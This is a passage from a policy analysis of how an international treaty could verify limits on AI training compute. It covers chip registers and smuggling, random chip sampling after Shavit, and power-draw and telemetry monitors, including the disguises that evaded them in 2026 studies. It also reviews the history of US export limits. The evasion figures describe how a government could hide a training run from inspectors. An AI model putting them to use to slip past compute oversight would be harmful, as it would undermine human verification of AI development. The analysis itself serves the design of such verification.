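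Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, though this figure is a guess. The chips are missing only from public records, so most are probably in ordinary commercial use. Governments could learn much more by ordering manufacturers and distributors to hand over their sales records. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, but that this could change as governments recognise the strategic importance of AI.

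Even so, a million chips, if they were all H100s, would make up about 60 of the smallest violating stocks, at 16,250 chips each. A register that covered 99% of the world's 20.2 million chips would miss about 200,000, enough for 12 such stocks. To miss fewer than 16,250, it would have to be more than 99.9% complete. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it could miss only about one chip in 12,400. The total includes chips both faster and slower than the H100, so these ratios show only the scale of the problem.

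Smuggled chips are a particular concern because a government that wanted a secret stock could buy them without appearing in any sales record. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for six such stocks.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million chips would set an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, but electricity use sets a tighter one for a single site. A million H100s would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and no government could expect to hide that in one place. Physical detection therefore still rules out the largest secret projects, but finding smaller ones requires records.

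Few of the missing chips can be Rubins, which are so new that a verification regime that started soon could track nearly all of them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips. In addition, more than 80% of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched for data centres would spend most of their time on the wrong ones. If tracking prevents new chips from disappearing, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

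But tracking Rubins leaves much less room for error. At eight chips per server, 16,250 H100s fill about 2,030 servers, and losing that many would be hard to explain. The 460 Rubins fit in six and a half racks. They are less than 2% of the 27,500 planned for the site in Japan, so a seemingly minor error in one data centre's records could hide an entire violating stock.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for processing losses. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

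The agency sets a detection time for each quantity. For material that a country could quickly turn into a weapon, such as separated plutonium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month. For plutonium in spent fuel, which needs more processing first, the goal is three months. A treaty on AI training would also need both a quantity and a time, because the amount of training compute a stock of chips can supply depends on how long it runs.

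Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the IAEA had set its quantities far too high. Their report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, pointed out that the agency's figures assumed an unsophisticated bomb design, although many of the countries under inspection had advanced nuclear industries and much of the relevant knowledge was already public. They concluded that inspectors should assume a skilled violator and that the IAEA should cut its quantities about eightfold, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA kept the higher figures.

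The choice between 16,250 H100s and 460 Rubins depends on the same kind of assumption. The higher number applies if the violator has four-year-old chips and trains with 16-bit numbers, and the lower one if it has the newest chips and uses 4-bit training, which NVIDIA has described in public. The gap is 35-fold, much wider than the one Cochran and Paine objected to. Their reasoning applies at least as well here, since the governments most likely to run a secret training project are also among the most technically capable.

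Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. Plutonium passes through a processing plant as liquid and powder, so even an honest operator's measurements leave some of it unaccounted for. But physics limits how little plutonium a bomb can contain, so the IAEA could keep its figure for plutonium unchanged for decades. A figure for chips goes out of date with each new generation, and better training algorithms separately reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs.

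Faster detection would help, but the IAEA's strictest goal would not be enough. A violator with 30 days would need about 2,760 Rubins in NVFP4 to reach 10^26 FLOP. Such a site would draw about 7 MW, still below the level at which satellites detect sites well. Inspectors would have to find and stop the run within three weeks to force the violator to use a 10 MW site.

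## How many declared chips inspectors must sample

After owners declare their chips, inspectors still have to check that nobody is using them for prohibited training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes examining a random sample instead of every chip, and estimates that 232 inspectors could police training runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide. Faster chips raise that number. For the same number of Rubin chips, the paper's method gives 309 inspectors if violators train in BF16 and about 2,700 if they train in NVFP4.

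### How the scheme works

Training a large model splits its weights (parameters) across the memory of many chips. In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the weights it holds to the owner's storage. The software also records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents. The timing must be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could swap in weights that wouldn't raise suspicion.

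Developers keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors select a chip, they check its serial number, look for physical tampering and read the hashes of the model snapshots recorded on it. The owner must then produce a transcript that leads to each snapshot. Computers that both sides trust re-run parts of the training to test the transcript, so the inspectors never see the model or its data.

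A single snapshot from a prohibited run, or a single chip with signs of tampering, is enough to expose the run. The sample therefore only needs to include one of the chips that took part.

### The sampling formula

In Shavit's notation, H is the threshold and C is the number of chips. The example uses a chip speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to the H100's 16-bit peak.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
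| H | Threshold, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| C | Chips in the stock | 10 million |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| T_m | Inspection period | 30 days |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Required probability of detection | 90% |

The stock counts chips worldwide because several owners could each lend a few to one training run. Inspectors who checked each owner separately might miss that run.

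1. A run of H operations over T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips, here about 3,820.
2. These chips make up a share H / (a × T × C) of the stock, or 0.038%.
3. A chip records f × T_m = 3 snapshots on average in 30 days. Because they occur at random, the chance that it records none is e^(−3), or 5%. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−f × T_m), or 95%.
4. Multiplying the last two results gives x, the chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part and holds a snapshot. Here x is 0.0363%.
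5. If inspectors sample s chips in each period, they miss the run in one period with probability (1 − x)^s. The run lasts T / T_m periods, so they miss it altogether with probability (1 − x)^(s × T / T_m).
6. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives:

**s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × T_m / T**

In the example, s is about 6,340 chips every 30 days, or 77,200 a year.

When x is small, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x. Substituting this and multiplying by 365 / T_m gives the number of samples per year:

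**Samples per year ≈ 365 × [−ln(1 − p)] / (1 − e^(−f × T_m)) × a × C / H**

With the values in the table, the coefficient of a × C / H is 884. Inspectors therefore need about 2.4 samples for every threshold-sized run that the whole stock could complete in a year at full speed.

Doubling the speed of every chip doubles the number of chips inspectors must sample, even if the total stock stays the same size. The prohibited run needs only half as many chips, so each inspection is half as likely to find one of them. Doubling the number of chips at the same speed has the same effect, because the chips used in the run are then half as large a share of the stock.

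The length of the run, T, cancels out of the approximation. A developer who uses half as many chips for twice as long halves the chance that any one inspection succeeds, but gives inspectors twice as many attempts. Shavit finds that, under the exact formula, making a run up to 100 times as long lowers the probability of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the developer either.

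### From samples to inspectors

Shavit applies the formula to real and projected models, using the same chip and a 90% chance of detection. The projections follow Chinchilla, a 2022 method for matching the amount of training data to a model's size.

| Training run | FLOP | Samples a year, 100,000 chips | Samples a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
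| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The figure of 60 is slightly too high; the exact formula gives 45. A run of that size would occupy about half of the 100,000 chips, so x is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

To estimate staffing, Shavit assumed several more years of progress, with 10 million chips worldwide that each perform 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Catching a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would then take about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Checking that many chips is easier when owners send them to a central site.

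The next table repeats the calculation for Rubin. It also doubles the stock, since there are already about 20 million frontier AI chips.

| Chip speed | Chips in a 30-day run | Samples a year, 10 million chips | Samples a year, 20 million chips | Inspectors for 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's future chip | 1,273 | 232,000 | 463,000 | 463 |
| Rubin, BF16 | 955 | 309,000 | 618,000 | 618 |
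| Rubin, FP8 | 218 | 1.35 million | 2.70 million | 2,702 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 109 | 2.70 million | 5.40 million | 5,403 |

Shavit's guess about future hardware was close for 16-bit training, where Rubin is only a third faster than the chip assumed in the estimate. Nearly all of the increase comes from shorter number formats. If training used NVFP4, a 4-bit format, a stock of 20 million chips would require 19 times as many inspectors as the IAEA had.

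Most of today's 20 million chips are slower than Rubin. Inspectors who gave every chip the same chance of selection would still need the Rubin figures, because a violator could train on Rubins alone. Inspectors could sample fewer chips by making each chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed. With equal numbers of H100s and Rubins, this would cut the BF16 sample by more than a third. The sample size would then depend on the total computing power of the stock, which grows when chips get faster or companies buy more of them.

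The choice of threshold matters even more. For 20 million Rubins in NVFP4, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require about 535,000 samples a year. The 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would require 53 million, more than two a year for every chip in the world, so sampling would no longer save any work.

### What the estimate assumes

Shavit assumes that violators use every chip at its full peak speed, which makes the required sample larger than necessary. At 40% utilisation, a run occupies two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors need only 40% as many samples. At 5,700 trillion FLOP/s, the speed estimated for a dense model on Rubin with current software, inspectors would need about 440,000 samples a year, instead of 2.7 million, from 10 million chips. They could start with the smaller number, but would have to add staff as training software improved.

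The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped legally soon afterwards. Inspectors can count on finding evidence only if the run continues for another H operations. To have a 90% chance of catching any given run above 10^25 FLOP, they would have to set H at 5 × 10^24 and take twice as many samples. Shavit thinks missing a smaller violation may matter little, since a model improves slowly as its training compute grows.

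Detection can also happen as late as 30 days after training ends, when the developer may have copied the model. That may be acceptable for a reporting law, but enforcing a ban requires stopping the run earlier. Inspectors could do this by sampling continually and aiming to detect runs that have used only a fraction of the threshold compute, which again increases the number of samples.

A harder problem is that most existing chips lack the secure logging the scheme needs. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips would withstand a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections from leading companies. Fixing hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips, and at $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt from logging until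 there is a reliable way to tell training from other work, such as climate modelling.

Even a genuine snapshot is useful only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript. Shavit leaves this as an open problem, and researchers have already found ways to fool an earlier method of checking training records. The estimate of 1,000 chips per inspector includes the physical inspection but not the computing needed to re-run parts of the training.

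Finally, C has to include every chip. Inspectors can't select a chip that is missing from the register, so taking more samples won't expose undeclared chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise treats the value of chip monitoring as dependent on how much of the total stock it covers.

### Runs near the frontier

Shavit expected faster chips and better algorithms to increase the number of samples needed to catch a model of a given capability, but argued that the most worrying runs may be among the largest of their time, and that these should remain detectable with few samples.

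The arithmetic supports this for very large runs. Shavit's biggest example is a 10-trillion-parameter model trained with 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Even if it were trained in NVFP4, it would require only about 2,000 samples a year from 10 million Rubins, which two inspectors could collect.

But this doesn't help a government that has to enforce a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a single rack of Rubins can now reach in under four months. It also depends on dangerous capabilities staying near the frontier. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep catching models of that capability, inspectors would have to sample three times as many chips each year, even if chips got no faster.

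### Continuous monitoring

The alternative to sampling is to monitor all declared chips continuously. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests stationing inspectors permanently at some sites, in addition to periodic inspections, and notes that the START I nuclear treaty did the same. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a fuller version, in which owners move their chips to facilities monitored with cameras, power and network measurements, and checks on declared work. They argue that because this covers each chip individually, it does not become less effective when a violation needs less compute. Costs still rise, because more owners can then break the rules.

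Several experiments from 2026 suggest that instruments could do much of the monitoring. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings such as power, temperature and memory use once a second from the chips' built-in counters. Across nine NVIDIA chip models, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the type of disguise was new to the program. The owner also controls the software that reports the readings, so the method needs tamper protection that does not yet exist.

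An external sensor avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and identified the type of workload it was running with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28–69%, so a violator using them would need more chips or more time. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, and probably a permanent presence on site.

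Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but recorded only permitted work beforehand, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An owner could defeat it by secretly training while inspectors made the initial recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely.

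One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at the rate it implies, 10 million chips would produce about 27 million false alarms a day. Inspectors could not investigate each one, so they would have to look for alarms that persist on many chips at once. That pattern is easier to detect when a training run uses thousands of H100s than when it uses a few hundred Rubins.

A single power meter for a whole facility would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection over a full day in at most 13% of cases, and in small-scale tests that disguise required 93–267%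 more compute to train an equally good model.

This method is weaker against the small runs that fast chips make possible. In the simulation, the main training run accounts for 90% of the power used for AI work, and four smaller runs account for 1.25% each. A run hidden on 460 of the 27,500 Rubins at the planned Japanese site would use under 2% of its chips, about the size that the simulation treats as background. Inspectors would probably need a meter on each rack to detect it.

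Measuring total energy doesn't solve this problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an owner of A100s could do while keeping the electricity reading plausible. Even with the strictest additional checks in the paper, hidden work could reach 5.9% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. At the Japanese site, with BF16 as the declared format, the same percentage would allow about 10^26 FLOP in 180 days.

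*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes sampling records instead of chips. A device would store a hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre, and inspectors would ask the owner to account for a random selection of the records. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much data the site handled. The device is meant to stop the owner from secretly taking a trained model out of the building, and faster chips do not make that model smaller. It would not detect a hidden training run directly.

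## How laws and export controls have responded to faster hardware

For more than three decades, the United States has been revising its legal limit on the speed of computers that companies can export freely to countries such as China. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, then 93-fold under a new formula between 2006 and 2023. AI thresholds are much newer. Most of the laws that contain them allow for changes, but the EU, California and New York have so far kept theirs at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

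### Export limits from 1991 to 2002

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly, and for seven years they did so by naming the ten or so fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the two countries replaced the list in 1991 with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This measure combined a computer's speeds on several kinds of arithmetic into one number. Companies had to meet special licensing and security conditions to export faster machines.

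| Date announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 these limits applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Allies had looser limits or none. The 1996 and 1999 figures come from *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, gives the figures for 2000 and 2001, and the GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the last figure.

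Ordinary computers soon passed the older limits. In October 1999 a single Pentium III, a common PC processor, ran at 1,710 MTOPS, fast enough to count as a supercomputer under the 1994 limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. If the 1996 limits had stayed in force, companies would have needed licences to sell many office computers to China.

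The government often chose a new limit by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. The 1999 limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS were just above the 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS expected of computers with four and eight Pentium processors in July 2000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was roughly the speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

### When a performance limit can work

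Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit makes sense only if some important security problems require high-performance computers, hostile countries have the skills to use those computers for such problems, and governments can control who gets the machines.

These conditions define a range for the limit. The bottom of the range is the performance of the fastest computer that a hostile country can get anyway, either by building it or because governments cannot control its sale. Sales are harder to control when computers are small, when companies sell thousands of them through many dealers, or when buyers can easily add processors later. A limit below this level burdens exporters without denying anyone much computing power.

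The top of the range depends on the military tasks the computers are used for. Each task has a minimum performance below which the answer comes too late or is too crude to be useful. The limit should be below the minimum for the least demanding task that hostile countries cannot already perform with the computers available to them. Goodman and colleagues used the minimum a task needs, not the performance of the machines in use, because engineers tend to use the fastest machine they can afford.

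In mid-1995, the bottom of the range for export-control thresholds was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One group of weapons-research tasks needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. The limit in force was 1,500. In January 1996 the government raised it to 7,000 for civilian buyers, at the top of the range, and 2,000 for military buyers, still below the bottom.

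Goodman and colleagues expected the bottom of the range to reach 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing that a given task needed, so the range could close from both sides unless more demanding tasks appeared. They recommended a review at least once a year, using a published method and reliable data. In the past, they wrote, governments had put off reviews until industry pressure became intense. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them.

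The top of the range proved hard to measure. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out what performance particular countries would need for military uses. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer followed up the Stanford study with *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), they concluded that neither they nor the government had enough information to tell which countries could use the computers productively.

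The same reasoning applies to a limit on AI training. The bottom of the range is the largest training run that a government could hide, which is almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP for a 180-day run on Rubins if inspectors can find only sites above 10 MW. The top is the least compute that would produce a dangerous model, which nobody knows. Tracking each chip from the factory, which export officials could not do with personal computers, could lower the bottom of the range.

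### Disputes over the increases

In 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the President to justify each increase in the export-control speed threshold for computers sold to countries such as China and Russia. He had to address whether other countries already sold computers of that speed, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. Each increase could take effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days in 2000 and has been 60 days since 2001.

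GAO reviewed the justifications and found all of them inadequate. In 1999 it objected that the President's report had discussed the computer industry's economic importance instead of providing the national security assessment the law required. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made similar criticisms of the increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

The increase to 190,000 in 2002 had the weakest justification. The President's report named ten companies that would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one by May, and that some of the others had no plans to. The forecast came from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department did no formal study of its own.

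American companies also had little to gain from the change. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15 of them. An Energy Department agency had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. According to the Defense Department's figures, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of its military computing needs.

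The government raised the limits mainly because it could no longer enforce the old ones. The President's 1999 report concluded that computers of every speed had military uses, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. Officials therefore based the limits on what they could control. *High Performance Computers* says that controls are easy to enforce on the most advanced models, which a few companies make in small numbers, but difficult once similar machines reach the mass market. It also argues that raising the limits regularly keeps American companies competitive. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) simply cited continuing technological advancement as the reason for the increase to 28,000 MTOPS.

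Clustering strengthened the government's case for raising export limits, because anyone could link uncontrolled computers into a more powerful system. GAO found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS when the export limit was 28,000, and concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. In 2002 the State Department used the same argument to defend raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, but a Defense Department analysis had found that clusters could not match a single high-performance computer. Home-made clusters also took a lot of skilled work to operate.

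The government was right that the limits had to rise, since desktop computers passed several of them within a few years. GAO was also right that officials had not worked out what they would give up by raising the limits, and in 2002 they relied on an incorrect market forecast. The higher limit also exempted more computers from post-export inspections, which were already failing. More than 700 checks in China were overdue, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

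The United States had also acted alone. Governments normally agree on export limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on goods with both military and civilian uses. Other members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2002. They agreed to raise it to 190,000 that December, and the United States added the change to its general control list a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

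### A new unit in 2006

By then, experts in government and industry considered MTOPS a poor measure. It included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do quickly to handle video and sound. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific capability of computers with such processors by as much as a factor of two. Officials had considered counting processors instead, but that and the other alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

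The new unit, the weighted teraflop (WT), counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. Vector computers got the higher weight because the government considered them more important for national security. A limit of 0.75 WT therefore allowed about 0.83 trillion operations per second on a vector computer and 2.5 trillion on a non-vector computer.

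The limit also rose when the unit changed. The old limit of 190,000 MTOPS equals 0.19 trillion theoretical operations per second, so an ordinary computer could now be more than ten times as fast without needing an export licence. The two formulas do not convert exactly, but that cannot explain such a large difference. The bureau justified the new level partly by pointing to Chinese clusters that were already among the world's fastest computers.

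| Year | Limit (WT) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 |
| 2011 | 1.5 |
| 2012 | 3 |
| 2014 | 8 |
| 2016 | 12.5 |
| 2017 | 16 |
| Between 2017 and 2023 | 29 |
| 2023 | 70 |

Each increase in the threshold followed improvements in the computers on the market. The Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) says the rise to 1.5 WT would keep leading-edge computers under control and release older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) attributes the rise from 3 to 8 WT to processors with more cores that could each do more 64-bit arithmetic. The 2023 increase came because large commercial servers, used for work such as banking and fraud detection, were close to 29 WT. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says 70 WT should leave enough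 room for a few years' growth.

From 1991 to 2002, the limit nearly doubled every year on average. From 2006 to 2023, it grew by a factor of about 1.31 a year, close to the 1.36 that Epoch AI measured for the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips. Wassenaar members must agree unanimously on a new limit, which each government must then adopt. The increase to 1.5 WT took 18 months to go from agreement to American law, and the increase to 70 WT took 15. Rubin followed the GB200 by about two years, so a similar procedure for AI chips could take most of the time between chip generations.

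The weighted teraflop also does not capture the main recent gain in AI chips. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit training on Rubin gives up to 8.75 times the speed, but the chip's rating in weighted teraflops stays the same because only 64-bit operations count. In October 2022 the United States added separate controls on AI chips, with a limit equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. NVIDIA's A100, at 4,992, was just above it.

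### What can move in AI rules

AI rules differ in who can change their thresholds, and some thresholds change without any official decision. The table includes two American rules that are no longer in force and a cost test from earlier state bills.

| Rule | What moves | Who or what moves it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer export limit | Speed in MTOPS, later WT | US government, usually after Wassenaar agreement | Up every time |
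| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Either; unchanged so far |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Legislature, advised by a state agency | Either; unchanged so far |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Legislature | Either; unchanged so far |
| $100 million cost test | Amount of compute that the money buys | Market prices | Up as computing gets cheaper |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Commerce Secretary | Either; revoked before any change |
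| AI diffusion rule, chip quotas | Number of chips within a fixed TPP | Chip makers, by selling faster chips | Down |
| AI diffusion rule, model threshold | 10^26 operations | Developers of open-weight models | Up only |

The EU has the most direct power to revise its threshold. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including developments such as algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission had not used this power by late July 2026.

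The EU AI Act does not specify whether faster hardware should raise or lower its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. One reason to raise it is that cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above the threshold. But better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which favors lowering it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold itself, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. An outdated threshold is therefore less harmful in the EU than it would be in a treaty that banned all training above a fixed amount of compute.

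California's SB 53 gives its agency less power, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them. Its recommendations are meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of AI development. If the largest training runs keep growing, that aim points towards a higher threshold, even though smaller models may also become more dangerous.

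SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Faster chips do not affect that test directly. If they made a training run of 10^26 FLOP affordable for a small company, the company would become a frontier developer by doing the run, but it would avoid the duties reserved for large developers.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 identified large developers by their computing costs, but later amendments replaced that test with one based on revenue. The 10^26 threshold is part of the statute's definitions, so ordinarily only the legislature could change it.

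### How cost tests move

The original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined the same two thresholds. It based cost on average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, while the $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation.

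A test that requires a training run to cost more than $100 million becomes harder to meet as chips improve. In the standard example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 16,250 H100s 180 days, or about 70 million chip-hours, and would meet the test if an H100 rented for at least $1.43 an hour. The same run takes 460 Rubins about 2 million chip-hours, so a Rubin would have to rent for more than $50 an hour. If the run needed 1,100 to 2,000 Rubins, as it probably would with current software, the rental price would have to be about $12 to $21 an hour.

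Because these bills applied only to models that met both tests, the cost test could exempt runs well above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose $100 million buys exactly 10^26 FLOP today. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the same money will buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in five years. Raising the dollar figure with inflation would exempt even larger runs.

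A threshold based on training cost suits a law meant to spare small companies, because it tracks what a developer can afford. It is less suitable for limiting dangerous capabilities, because a model does not become safer when it becomes cheaper to train. It would also be hard to apply to a secret government project, because inspectors could count the chips they found but would have no rental bill for chips the government owned or had smuggled.

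### Federal AI rules and the diffusion rule

Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold. It required the Commerce Secretary to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update the definitions regularly. President Trump revoked the order before the department had finalised new definitions.

The Commerce Department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025. The rule exempted close allies from limits on the number of AI chips they could buy, kept strict controls on countries such as China, and gave most other countries quotas. A typical country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. Smaller orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, did not count towards the quota.

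| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 5,640 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 192 |

A quota set in TPP automatically allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster, but it does not hold training compute constant, because TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one. Running for 180 days at 40% utilisation, a full country quota of H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, while a full quota of Rubins could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP with 4-bit numbers. A single buyer's yearly allowance of 192 Rubins could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, four times the EU threshold.

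The rule also required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, except to certain trusted destinations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one were exempt, so the threshold would rise whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model.

Goodman and colleagues used the same reasoning for the bottom of their range, since controlling a model achieves little if a better one is free to download. But the rule did not consider whether the freely available models were safe. If a developer had released the weights of a dangerous model, the rule would have stopped controlling closed models that were slightly weaker but still dangerous. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that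 it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

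## Whether thresholds should be indexed to hardware

Indexing a threshold to hardware means raising it by a set rule as chips get faster. A rule that kept the number of chips needed to exceed the limit at 16,250 would by now have raised a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 1.8 × 10^27. Violations would be no easier to hide, but developers could legally train with 18 times as much compute, and better algorithms would let them get more capability from each operation. That may be acceptable in a law that only requires reports, but it is a bad rule for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models.

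### The case for raising the limit

The argument has four steps.

1. A limit that nobody can verify is worth little, because governments won't keep to it if they suspect their rivals of cheating.
2. Faster chips reduce the smallest hidden stock that could break a fixed limit.
3. Inspectors do not get better at finding small stocks at the same pace.
4. The limit should therefore rise with chip speed, so that breaking it always takes a stock large enough to find.

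US officials reasoned in much the same way when they raised export limits on computers that they could no longer control.

Under the formula N × P × u × T = C, the threshold has to rise in proportion to peak throughput if the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run stay the same. Rubin's peak in FP8 is 17.7 times the H100's in BF16. The table gives the new threshold for each chip and format, starting from 10^26 FLOP on H100s in BF16. The last column holds the site's power constant instead of its number of chips.

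| Violator's chip and format | Threshold that keeps the stock at 16,250 chips | Threshold that keeps the site at 16 MW |
|---|---|---|
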